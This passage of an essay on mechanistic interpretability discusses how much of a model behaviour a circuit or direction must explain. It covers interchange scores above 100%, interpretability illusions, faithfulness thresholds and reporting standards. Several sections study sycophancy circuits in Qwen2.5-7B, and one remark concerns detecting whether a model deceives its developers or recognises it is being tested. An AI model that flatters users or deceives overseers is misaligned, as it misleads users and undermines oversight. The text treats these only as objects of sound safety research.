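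Removing a random direction changed the text of more than 40 of the 50 answers in each run but barely changed the number of derails. The fitted direction's effect therefore doesn't come simply from disturbing the model.

Across both runs, derails fell 68%, from 44 to 14. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction "carries most of the behavior rather than all of it". This is a fair description, although the reduction in the first run was only 57%.

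Some of the 14 remaining derails may be due to an imprecise estimate of the direction. The directions estimated from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If each was the same true direction plus an independent error, removing either one would leave about 18% of the signal along the true direction. The remaining derails could also depend on other directions, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

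### A sentiment direction that scored 109.8%

A third test, called an interchange, doesn't require choosing a strength. It is activation patching restricted to one direction, and it replaces only the component along *v* with its value from the other input.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used interchanges to study how models represent sentiment. They fitted directions to short artificial film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." Four of their methods used only the activations, sometimes with positive and negative labels. One of these was the difference of means that Jalal-Kamali later used.

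The fifth method, distributed alignment search, learns the direction by performing the interchange and adjusting the direction to move the output further towards the answer for the other input. In Pythia-1.4b, the learned direction scored 109.8% on new artificial reviews, where 100% means the interchange moves the logit difference as far as switching the whole input does. The other four methods scored 63 to 74%, and a random direction scored 0.4%. On sentences from real film reviews, the learned direction scored 47.0% and the other four methods scored 18 to 31%.

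Removing the direction also eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying real reviews. For example, a model that was right 90% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50% would fall to about 60%. Tigges and colleagues write that a single direction "mostly captures" sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether one direction is enough and asks whether the representation also varies with how the sentiment is used.

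The 109.8% is odd because copying a single direction apparently had more effect than copying the model's entire state at the same place, which includes that direction and scores exactly 100%. Tigges and colleagues made the interchange at every token position of a layer, and later layers receive nothing else that differs between the two inputs, so copying the entire state must reproduce the other run.

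### Why a part can exceed the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. "To first order" means treating the output as responding in proportion to each change. Under this approximation, if copying the whole state moves the logit difference by 4 points and copying one direction moves it by 6, then copying everything except that direction must move it by −2.

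The direction can carry more than all of the behaviour even if no opposing mechanism contributes −2. For example, suppose that a state has only two coordinates, that switching the input changes them by (2, −2), and that the output rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second.

| What is copied | Change in the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (2, −2) | 6 − 2 = 4 |
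| First coordinate only | (2, 0) | 6 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, −2) | −2 |

Switching the input moves the state only along the diagonal (1, −1). Copying the component along this diagonal gives an effect of exactly 4 points. Copying the component along the perpendicular diagonal, (1, 1), has no effect, because switching the input doesn't move the state in that direction. Copying only the first coordinate moves the state by (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, −1) and (1, 1). The (1, −1) part contributes 2 points and the (1, 1) part contributes 4, so two-thirds of the effect comes from a movement that switching the input never causes.

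A real opposing mechanism can also produce a share above 100%, which is probably why the garden-path circuit scored 3.48. The size of the score doesn't show which explanation is right.

In simple cases, the largest possible excess depends on one angle, *θ*, between the direction in which the input moves the state and the direction to which the output responds:

Largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos *θ*)

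The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between these two. In the example, *θ* is about 63°, so the largest possible effect is about 6.5 points, or 1.6 times the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° for tasks with two possible answers, at the model's last state before the output. That angle gives a largest possible effect of about 3.3 times the whole. A method that selects for larger effects will tend to find such a direction, whether or not the model's state moves along it.

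### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state, where copying the whole state gives exactly the total effect. They trained distributed alignment search with its usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. The learned direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and its median was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total, depending on the model.

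They then started from the same initial directions but used a loss that penalised any distance from the total effect, above or below. The effects of the learned directions were then a median of 3.0% from the total, so most of the excess had come from the original loss.

The same problem arises inside the network, where a single position usually carries only part of the total effect. In six small models, the cross-entropy version had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations it changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. An excess remained at most locations when the loss targeted the total effect, but most of the excess disappeared when the loss targeted the effect of copying the whole state at that location.

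A direction trained to have a certain effect has it partly by construction. The difference of means provides more independent evidence, since it also came close to the whole-state effect at most locations without being trained to match it. These results measure only the size of the effect, which many directions can match, so they don't show that a method has found the direction the model uses.

The original 109.8% is weak evidence of such an excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code with three different starting directions and got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0 to 137.4%. The interval includes both 100% and the published figure. The code also trained the direction only at the adjective but tested it at every position, so training did not directly optimize the effect that the score measures.

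The problem is clearer in CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects. Distributed alignment search scored a median of two to three times as much as whole-state copying, depending on model size. Such a ranking favours methods trained to produce large effects, even if they are no better at finding what the model uses.

### A check for learned directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever researchers report the effect of a learned direction:

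1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same location, with a confidence interval. Because a location may work only in combination with another, also measure what it adds when copied together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger figure.
2. Divide the learned effect by this figure. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not treat it as stronger evidence.
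3. If copying the whole state has no reliable positive effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the interchange with the attention patterns frozen, because a learned direction can make later positions attend to a location that otherwise gets little attention. For example, at the word "cherished" in a film review, the learned direction at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 86% of the total effect, while copying the whole state produced only about 10%, a ratio of 8.5. Freezing attention reduced the learned direction's effect to 9%. Without the comparison, a researcher might have concluded that most of the sentiment passes through this word at that layer.

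A ratio below 1 is not evidence against a direction, since a real mechanism may be spread over several locations. The check also applies only to interchanges. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test adding or removing directions, so their figures do not show that Jalal-Kamali's 68% is too high.

### The earlier dispute over illusions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) first raised the concern that a learned direction can create an effect instead of finding one. The paper illustrates this with a network that turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always *x*. Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so the paper calls it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the paper calls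 it dormant.

A researcher can also intervene on the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. If the input is 1 and the researcher copies the component along this direction from a run on 5, the three numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third number. This happens because the first number, which is disconnected from the output, differs by 4 between the two runs, and the interchange adds half of that difference to the second, dormant number. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the direction seems to carry the input although the network never uses it that way.

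They found a similar case in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. One search covered an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant, and another covered the residual stream. The table shows how far each interchange reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference disappears, and above 100% the model favours the wrong name on average.

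| What is copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues consider the MLP direction an illusion because most of its effect depends on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. They accept the residual-stream direction, which keeps most of its effect without the corresponding part and closely matches what the name movers read. Both directions have a larger effect than the whole activation, so a larger effect does not by itself show that a direction is wrong.

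Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They show that the third number in the small network, which both sides regard as a correct explanation, also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Adding 2 to the third number and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third number's direction counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so an interchange from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

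Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They would regard such effects, if established, as interesting facts about the network's latent causal structure.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the point about accuracy. Several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that removes nearly half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely reverses the answer by itself. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is hard to explain if the method finds only structure the model has learned.

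Wu and colleagues' objection seems to undermine the test based on disconnected parts, but it does not affect the simpler comparison between 46.7% for the MLP direction and −8% for the whole layer. The layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because similar directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

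Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether such effects should be called illusions, and their check would miss some disputed cases. In the three-number network, for example, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, so its ratio is 1.

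## Standards proposed for how much is enough

Researchers have proposed standards for how much of a behaviour a mechanism must account for, ranging from a fixed threshold to no required share. The standards differ largely because their proponents want explanations for different purposes.

### A pass mark of 85%

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared fast methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small. They aimed for circuits that contain 1 to 2% of the 32,491 connections between the model's components and recover at least 85% of its performance. They give no reason in the main text for choosing 85% over 80 or 90%.

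The 85% mark helped Hanna and colleagues test whether a circuit found on one task also works on another. For each task, they took the smallest circuit that reached the mark. Without a shared mark, a circuit might transfer well only because it contained more of the model. The mark reduced this problem but did not remove it, since the circuit for naming categories (diamonds are "gems") was still much larger than the one for matching capitals to countries. The category circuit did 61% as well on the capitals task as that task's own circuit, while the capitals circuit did only 20% as well on the category task as the category circuit.

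A circuit can also meet such a standard and still be incomplete. On the category task, one fast method found a circuit of about 2,000 connections that fully recovered the behaviour, while circuits built from exact patching measurements did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that the fast method may have missed important heads that work against the right answer.

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) adopted the 85% mark for a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of the study concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers instructed the model to be sycophantic in the clean run and to do the opposite in the corrupted run. The behaviour metric was the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a stored normal one. They also had another language model rate the sycophancy of newly generated responses.

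| | 9,776 connections | 99,979 connections |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered share | 16.9% | 76.8% |
| Share lost when the circuit is ablated | 101.1% | 100.2% |
| Sycophancy rating, intact model | 81.95 | 80.53 |
| Sycophancy rating, only the circuit intact | 27.38 | 75.07 |
| Sycophancy rating, circuit ablated | 20.35 | 20.46 |

Ablating the smaller circuit removes the whole effect, but that circuit alone produces little of it. The larger circuit misses the 85% threshold on stored answers, yet the model still gives sycophantic responses when only this circuit is intact. The rating with the opposite instruction was 22.84, so the larger circuit preserves about 91% of the difference in ratings and would meet the threshold on generated answers.

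Other circuits in the study meet the threshold without explaining sycophancy. The 3,000 highest-scoring connections recovered 103.0% and 97.9% of the model's activation along two sycophancy directions, but they did not form complete paths from the input. When the researchers required complete paths, they needed 16,451 connections for one direction, and their largest circuit for the other reached only 77.1%. Another circuit, with 2,998 connections, scored 91.6%, but it shows how an artificial push along one of these directions reaches the output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu stress that the model does not necessarily produce sycophancy that way without the push.

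Defenders of a pass mark could argue that conventions are always somewhat arbitrary, and that fixing one in advance stops researchers from choosing whatever threshold their circuit reaches. This defence is fair within one study but weaker across studies, because the choice of ablation can determine whether the same circuit scores above or below an 85% pass mark.

### Recovering nearly all of the loss

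A much stricter standard, proposed in an online discussion of the field's aims, applies to whole models. Researchers would have to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model well enough to capture 90% of what training put into it. Roughly, this means that an AI rebuilt from the explanation should perform as well as one trained with 90% of the original computing power. Meeting this standard would probably require recovering well over 99% of the loss.

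The required share is so high because extra training reduces the loss very slowly. Suppose loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05 and, as in the opening section, the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and the ablated model a loss of 10.

| Share of loss recovered | Resulting loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.35 | 11% |
| 99% | 3.07 | 63% |
| 99.8% | 3.016 | 90% |

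The exact figures depend on the assumed curve, but most of the difference between a capable model and a mediocre one lies in the last few per cent. This is why the GPT-4 dictionary discussed earlier could leave the model performing like one trained with about 10% of the compute.

This standard is most justified for questions such as whether a model is deceiving its developers, because the relevant computation could be rare and barely affect the average loss. But no explanation of a large language model comes close to meeting it, and one for a trillion-parameter model might need at least 100 million words. Explaining a high share also doesn't guarantee that the remainder is harmless, so under the proposal, the unexplained part must be no more important, bit for bit, than the explained part. This is hard to check without understanding the unexplained part, though supporters can answer that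 explaining a smaller share makes the problem worse. The standard is less useful for a single behaviour such as name completion, because there is no separate training run to compare the circuit with.

### Better than a random circuit

A recovered share is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary set of components would recover. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built this comparison into a set of statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from models that Tracr had compiled from code. The other four were circuits for completing names, completing a range of years, performing induction, and predicting variable names in Python documentation.

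Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to have the higher score.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model are statistically unrelated to those of the intact model.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than a connection on a random path added to it.

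The compiled circuits passed the tests. The induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, the Python circuit passed only the test for minimality, and the name-completion and year circuits passed none of the three. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the name-completion circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

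The equivalence test counts only which score is higher, so a circuit can fail because of small differences. A circuit that kept 99% of the margin on every prompt would fail because it would always score below the model. One that scored 3 points too high on half the prompts and 3 points too low on the rest would pass. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no significant departure from the ideal. This is more likely with little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss real departures.

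A circuit passes the looser tests if it does better than at least 90% of random circuits. The name-completion and year circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and Python circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30%. None of these results looks like luck, but a random circuit with 90% of the connections still lacks 10%, which may be enough to break a necessary step. Such a circuit is therefore easier to beat than its size suggests.

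Shi and colleagues also compared removing each circuit with removing random connections outside it. Removing the circuit did significantly more damage on every task. However, when they replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, removing the name-completion or year circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, as with the 26 and 144 heads discussed earlier. This did not happen under zero ablation. They conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

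Beating a random circuit is arguably too low a standard for an explanation. Researchers can raise it by choosing a harder comparison, such as a circuit that the same method found for a different task.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Li and Subramani (2026) made that comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, name completion and school science questions. For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, then defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits. The table gives results for Hanna and colleagues' search method.

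| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, so these circuits would pass a test against chance. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage, so the result is weak evidence about how the model performs any one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

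Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but they varied so much between prompts that no fixed set of neurons described a task well. Circuits of autoencoder features gave similar results in a preliminary test on one model.

In one comparison, the circuits depended more on the search method than on the task. Component circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that a single method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

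Some circuits do appear to be specific to their tasks. When Hanna and colleagues kept particular connections intact, most circuits recovered almost nothing on unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani instead removed whole components, along with any general-purpose functions they serve. They suggest that models may reuse such components because this helps them generalise. Addition was an exception even when whole components were removed. Removing those found only in its circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

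### Ranking methods instead of passing circuits

A researcher who wants to compare search methods doesn't need to decide when a circuit is good enough. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore score each method across many circuit sizes. Let *f*(*k*) be the recovered share of the circuit that a method finds when it may use a proportion *k* of the model's connections. The two metrics are:

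- Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*, where higher is better.
- Integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, where zero is best.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the researchers estimate them from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100%. They use two metrics because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" when looking for either the parts that help a model perform a task or every part with an effect, including harmful ones. A circuit with a recovered share of 130% improves a method's CPR but adds an error of 0.3 to its CMD. Dropping the negative name movers from the name-completion circuit would therefore tend to improve CPR and worsen CMD.

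The method of Hanna and colleagues did best overall. On name completion in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.22 and 0.74. Exact patching of every connection gave 0.02 on name completion in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, possibly because the researchers had to use fewer examples, or because this method tests each connection separately.

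Neither metric can be used to determine whether a particular circuit is good enough. The integral also gives little weight to small circuits, since those with up to 5% of the connections occupy only a twentieth of its range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 5% and everything above it would have a CMD of 0.05, which looks excellent. Mueller and colleagues present their way of accounting for size mainly as a relative comparison, and it works better for that purpose.

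### When the higher score belongs to the worse circuit

Such rankings assume that a higher score means a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this assumption on four language-model tasks, including name completion. They ran four automated search methods repeatedly and paired circuits of the same size from the same method. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's, then checked how often its answers agreed with the model's (or, on the year task, were valid) on 100 new prompts.

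| Search method | Pairs in which the worse circuit scored higher | Average loss of accuracy in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG (Hanna and colleagues) | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The score does better than chance, which would pick the worse circuit half the time. The losses are also small. The researchers ran each prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so a difference of one point is about 3 answers in 300, and some of the reversals may be noise. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that some disagreement is to be expected, because a small change in the probabilities can alter the top answer while a larger change elsewhere leaves it the same.

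The problem is more serious with other ablations. Scoring the same circuits with zero ablation ranked the worse Edge-SP circuit higher in 42.9% of pairs, with an average loss of 11.75 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates unusual inputs. To test this, they selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals whose restoration corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. Because they tried up to 50 sets per case, the result is better evidence that context can reverse a ranking than of how often it is the main cause.

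Their measure of quality is also limited, because they measured agreement with the model while replacing the signals outside the circuit, and a circuit can agree on every answer without using the model's mechanism. The conflict they found is therefore between two measures of behaviour, and a researcher who wanted the true mechanism might reject both circuits in a pair.

### Usefulness for a purpose

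In the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Nanda, announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for safety problems they care about. This standard sets no minimum share of a behaviour that an explanation must recover. Under it, the sparse feature circuit for telling professors from nurses was a success because it helped researchers make the classifier more accurate.

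Google DeepMind also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, steering it, reading its written reasoning, or training a small classifier (a probe) on its activations, and turning to more complex methods only if these fail. It still welcomes exploratory work, but recommends setting a time limit and ending with a proxy task as a check. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

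The change partly reflects doubt that anyone can explain a whole model. Introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, the podcast host Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda instead favours combining methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. If he is right, requiring an explanation to account for 99% of the loss would rule out every explanation available to developers.

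Critics object that improving results on a proxy task doesn't show that anyone understands the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by the blogger Yogesh, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. It points out that a tool that puts a model's internal states into words can describe reasoning the model didn't do. The sycophancy results support part of this objection, because pushing along a direction changed behaviour even though the direction carried only part of the normal effect.

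The pragmatic reply is that a claim of understanding also needs a test, and comparing a complex method with simple baselines at least shows whether it adds anything. Beating the baselines justifies using a mechanism to monitor or change a model, but not claiming that the model normally works by that mechanism. A proxy task can reveal only the failures its designers thought to include.

### Sketches and complete mechanisms

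Philosophers of science faced a similar question about biology. Carl Craver, who writes mainly about neuroscience, distinguishes a mechanism sketch from an ideally complete description of a mechanism. A sketch identifies some of the parts and what they do but leaves gaps, which scientists may mark openly as black boxes or hide behind vague words such as "process" and "represent". Most explanations fall between a sketch and a complete description.

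Craver separately distinguishes how a mechanism could work from how it actually works. An explanation can therefore be correct but incomplete, or detailed but wrong, and a recovered share doesn't distinguish these cases. For example, Redwood's highest-scoring hypothesis about induction heads got part of its share from four heads whose computations it left unspecified, which Craver would call black boxes.

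One objection is that a neural network's weights already describe it completely, but nobody could use that description. Craver answers that a description needs only the details relevant to the phenomenon under study. This is reasonable, but researchers still have to decide how large an effect a component must have to count as relevant, so the question of how much is enough remains.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask that an explanation match the model's internal states as well as its output. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it reproduces what the model does, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also correspond to the model's internal states. A table listing the right answer to every sum would perfectly meet the first standard for a network that adds, but it would fail the second because the network doesn't look up its answers.

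This standard comes closest to what most people mean by a mechanism. Its main difficulty is that several algorithms can match the same internal states, as the experiments on small Boolean networks showed. Checking the intermediate steps still rules out many false accounts, even when more than one account remains.

### Why a small share can be reported as the explanation

A mechanism that accounts for 17% or 30% of a behaviour fails most of these standards. There are four plausible reasons to propose one anyway, and they justify different claims.

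A mechanism may be necessary for a behaviour even if it recovers little of it. The sycophancy circuit with 9,776 connections recovered only 16.9% of the effect, but the effect disappeared without it. This result supports the claim that the model depends on the circuit, and it predicts what will happen if someone removes the circuit. It doesn't show that the circuit determines when the model is sycophantic. Li and Subramani's shared MLP blocks were also important for unrelated tasks, so a claim about one behaviour also needs evidence that removing the circuit leaves other behaviours mostly intact.

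A small mechanism may also have a large effect for its size. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a set of 50 connections that reproduced just 8.7% of the activation difference along a sycophancy direction. Ablating this set lowered the sycophancy rating by 34 points, while ablating a matched random set lowered it by 8. Such a result shows that influence is concentrated, and researchers can use it to decide where to look or intervene next. It doesn't show that the set is the main cause, because thousands of weaker connections could together contribute more.

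Researchers sometimes report only part of a mechanism because it is the only part they understand. Hanna and Mueller did this with their garden-path circuits, which were as large as they could label by hand. This justifies publishing a sketch but not calling it the explanation, since the boundary of the circuit depends on how much work the researchers could do. They also can't assume that the rest works in the same way, because the parts that are easiest to understand may be unusual.

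The strongest reason to accept a partial explanation is that the claim is about how a mechanism works, not how much of the behaviour it produces. Such a claim is supported when specific predictions hold, for example that switching grammatical features will make the model favour the other reading of a sentence. The effect has to be clearly larger than that of a suitable control, but it doesn't have to account for most of the behaviour. Such evidence justifies saying that the model has and uses a mechanism of a certain kind.

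The share of a behaviour that a mechanism accounts for matters when a researcher writes "the mechanism" instead of "a mechanism", which implies that nothing else of similar importance is involved. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested one sycophancy direction by replacing the model's activation along it with the value from the run with the opposite instruction. This removed 29.73% of the shift in preference towards sycophantic answers. Replacing everything in the same layer except that direction removed 48.51%. They describe the direction as a "causal but partial interface". It would be wrong to call it the mechanism of sycophancy, because the rest of the layer had a larger effect.

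## How reports deal with the paths they did not explain

Whether researchers should write "the mechanism" or "a mechanism" depends partly on what they know about the part of the behaviour it doesn't explain. The table compares ten claims with what the researchers measured and how they treated the unexplained part. Quotation marks in the table show the researchers' own words.

| Claim | Denominator | Share | Treatment of the remainder | Verb or phrase |
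|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: 26 heads choose the right name | The model's logit difference | 87% | Listed gaps and reported failed tests | "completes the bulk of" |
| Olsson and colleagues: induction heads produce most in-context learning | Fall in loss from token 50 to token 500 | None for large models | Warned that other mechanisms may have formed at the same time | "might" be the mechanism |
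| Redwood Research: two heads continue repeated text | The two heads' effect on the loss, on selected tokens | 35%, later 89% | Refined the account step by step | recovers |
| McDougall and colleagues: one head suppresses copying | The head's direct effect on predictions | 76.9% | Called the share a lower bound | explains |
| Chughtai and colleagues: a network multiplies matrices | Variance of the logits | 84.8% | Removed it, which lowered the loss | "completely characterize" |
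| Ameisen and colleagues: features link prompt and answer | Weighted influence on the output | 61% | Kept it in the graph as error nodes | "only a partial description" |
| Hanna and Mueller: grammatical features guide the reading of a sentence | The model's preference, above a fully ablated baseline | 7% to 348% | Expected many more features | "cannot claim" the full mechanism |
| Zhang and colleagues: four later heads relay little of Head 3's effect | Fall in R² when Head 3 is zeroed | 3% | Named routes they had not tested | does not run mainly through |
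| Jalal-Kamali: one direction produces clarifying questions | Number of clarifying questions | 68% | Acknowledged it in the claim itself | "carries most of" |
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu: one direction carries part of sycophancy | Shift in preference towards sycophantic answers | 29.73% | Measured the rest of the layer | "causal but partial interface" |

Stronger wording doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the behaviour was explained. Chughtai and colleagues used "completely" for a slightly lower percentage than the one Wang and colleagues called "the bulk". The two percentages have different denominators, so neither wording is wrong on the numbers alone.

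A claim that a few components "carry most" of an effect can even rest on measurements that aren't shares of a total. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), researchers patched attention heads one at a time in Gemma-4-26B, which reads images as well as text, and recorded how far each patch moved the model between an answer that matches objects and one that matches relations. Most heads had negligible effects. Two stood out, one in layer 28 that supported the relational answer and one in layer 12 that supported the object answer. The paper concludes that a few heads "carry essentially all of the causal signal". The patches show which heads have the largest individual effects, but, as in GPT-2 small, those effects need not add up to the total.

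### What a reader can conclude about other paths

If researchers don't mention other paths, readers learn only that the mechanism reached a certain score under certain conditions. For example, Stander and colleagues claimed a complete account, but their readers could not know that it left out the output layer's large bias. Researchers can also report a gap where readers may miss it, as Hanna and Mueller did when they put the low Gemma shares in an appendix.

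Mentioning other paths as a limitation weakens the claim that the proposed mechanism is the only one, but researchers usually don't say how much of the behaviour those paths account for. "Other heads may contribute" could refer to 1% of the behaviour or 60%. The limitation is more useful if researchers also say where others could look, as Zhang and colleagues did by listing the routes they had not tested.

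A control can estimate how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Removing Jalal-Kamali's direction prevented 30 clarifying questions and removing a random direction prevented 2, so disturbing the model accounts for only about 2 of the 30. Similarly, *Matching Object or Relation?* found that ablating the relational heads lowered performance on a set of visual puzzles more than ablating random heads did. Such controls bound how much of an effect any similar intervention would have, but they are poor at finding a specific rival mechanism. Three heads drawn at random from the 141 that are not name movers would include any of the eight backups only about one time in six.

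Researchers can test suspected rivals by removing or freezing them together with the proposed mechanism. Wang and colleagues discovered the backups this way. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, the researchers chose heads on 192 prompts, validated them on 200 pairs of prompts, and kept 500 further prompts for the final test. They fixed each head's role, as supporting or opposing the right answer, before ablating the groups separately and together, so they couldn't relabel a head to suit the result. A joint test still covers only the components researchers include in it.

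Reports are most informative when they identify another path and measure it, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did with the rest of the layer. Even an identified path may need more than one measurement, because its effect can change when other components are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one backup name mover, L11H2, raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 once the name movers have been removed.

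### Reporting rules in medicine

Medical researchers have agreed on what a study of mediation should report. Lee, Cashin and colleagues (2021), in *A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies*, published the AGReMA statement, a checklist of 25 items for studies that focus on mediation. A shorter version has nine items for studies in which mediation is secondary. They drew on an overview of 54 systematic reviews, which had found that incomplete reporting made studies hard to interpret or reproduce, and on three rounds of surveys with 19 experts. Among other things, they ask authors to report:

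- why the cause should affect the mediator, and why the mediator should affect the outcome
- whether the aim is to test for an effect or to estimate its size
- which direct or indirect effect they are studying
- the assumed causal structure, as a diagram that includes possible confounders (variables that influence two of the others and can make them look causally linked)
- why the analysis includes or excludes an interaction
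- how the results change under other assumptions
- estimates, with their uncertainty, of the cause's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome, and of the direct and indirect effects if the assumptions are plausible

Reporting the proportion mediated is optional. Lee and colleagues accept it as a descriptive summary with a confidence interval, but recommend focusing on the direct and indirect effects.

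One of their examples shows why this is good advice. Intensive treatment for high blood pressure raised the hazard of cardiovascular events by 12% through low diastolic pressure, and lowered it by 37% through other routes. If these two effects multiply, the treatment lowers the hazard by about 29% overall, and the proportion mediated is about −32% on a logarithmic scale. Reporting the two effects separately makes it clear that a treatment that helps overall also does some harm, which is hard to see from "−32%".

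*A New Tool for Reporting Mediation Analyses* (VanderWeele, Cashin and colleagues, 2022) describes the checklist as an aid to reflection, not a universal requirement. Published studies often fall short of the checklist. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* found that most studies included a causal diagram but left out possible confounders, and that most did not report uncertainty for the two steps of the mediated path.

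### The labels "full" and "partial"

Psychologists have often described mediation as full or partial. In Baron and Kenny's 1986 procedure, a researcher tests the cause's effect on the outcome, then tests it again while controlling for the mediator. The mediation counts as full if the remaining direct effect is no longer statistically significant, and partial if it still is. Rucker, Preacher and colleagues (2011), in *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology*, found these terms in more than a third of the mediation articles in two journals from 2005 to 2009, and argued against using them.

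They object that the labels depend heavily on statistical power. A small sample makes the remaining direct effect harder to detect, so the same mechanism can count as full in a small study and partial in a large one. The labels also depend on the strength of the original effect. Mediation is called "full" if controlling for the mediator moves the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06, but "partial" if it moves from 0.001 to 0.05.

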